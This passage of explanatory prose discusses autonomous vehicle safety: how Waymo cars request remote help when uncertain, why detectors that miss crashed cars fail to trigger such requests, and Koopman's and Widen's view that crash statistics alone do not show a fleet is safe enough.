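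The crash rates also reflect both software and human judgement, because cars request help from remote staff when their software is uncertain. Koopman considers this a sensible answer to rare hazards, provided that the car requests help when it needs it, the remote worker understands the scene, there is enough time, and mistakes are rare. The first condition is the hardest to meet for wrecks, because a detector that returns no box does not trigger a request, and closed-set detectors often assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

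Waymo agrees that crash statistics don't settle whether a car is safe enough. It makes that decision before each release, through its own safety framework and safety case, and uses the statistics to check the process afterwards. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm only a starting point. Koopman and Widen add conditions, including that cars must not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that prevented many collisions at intersections but hit more wrecks could still reduce total harm, but some of the remaining harm would fall on people stranded beside a crashed car and on the crews who come to help them.
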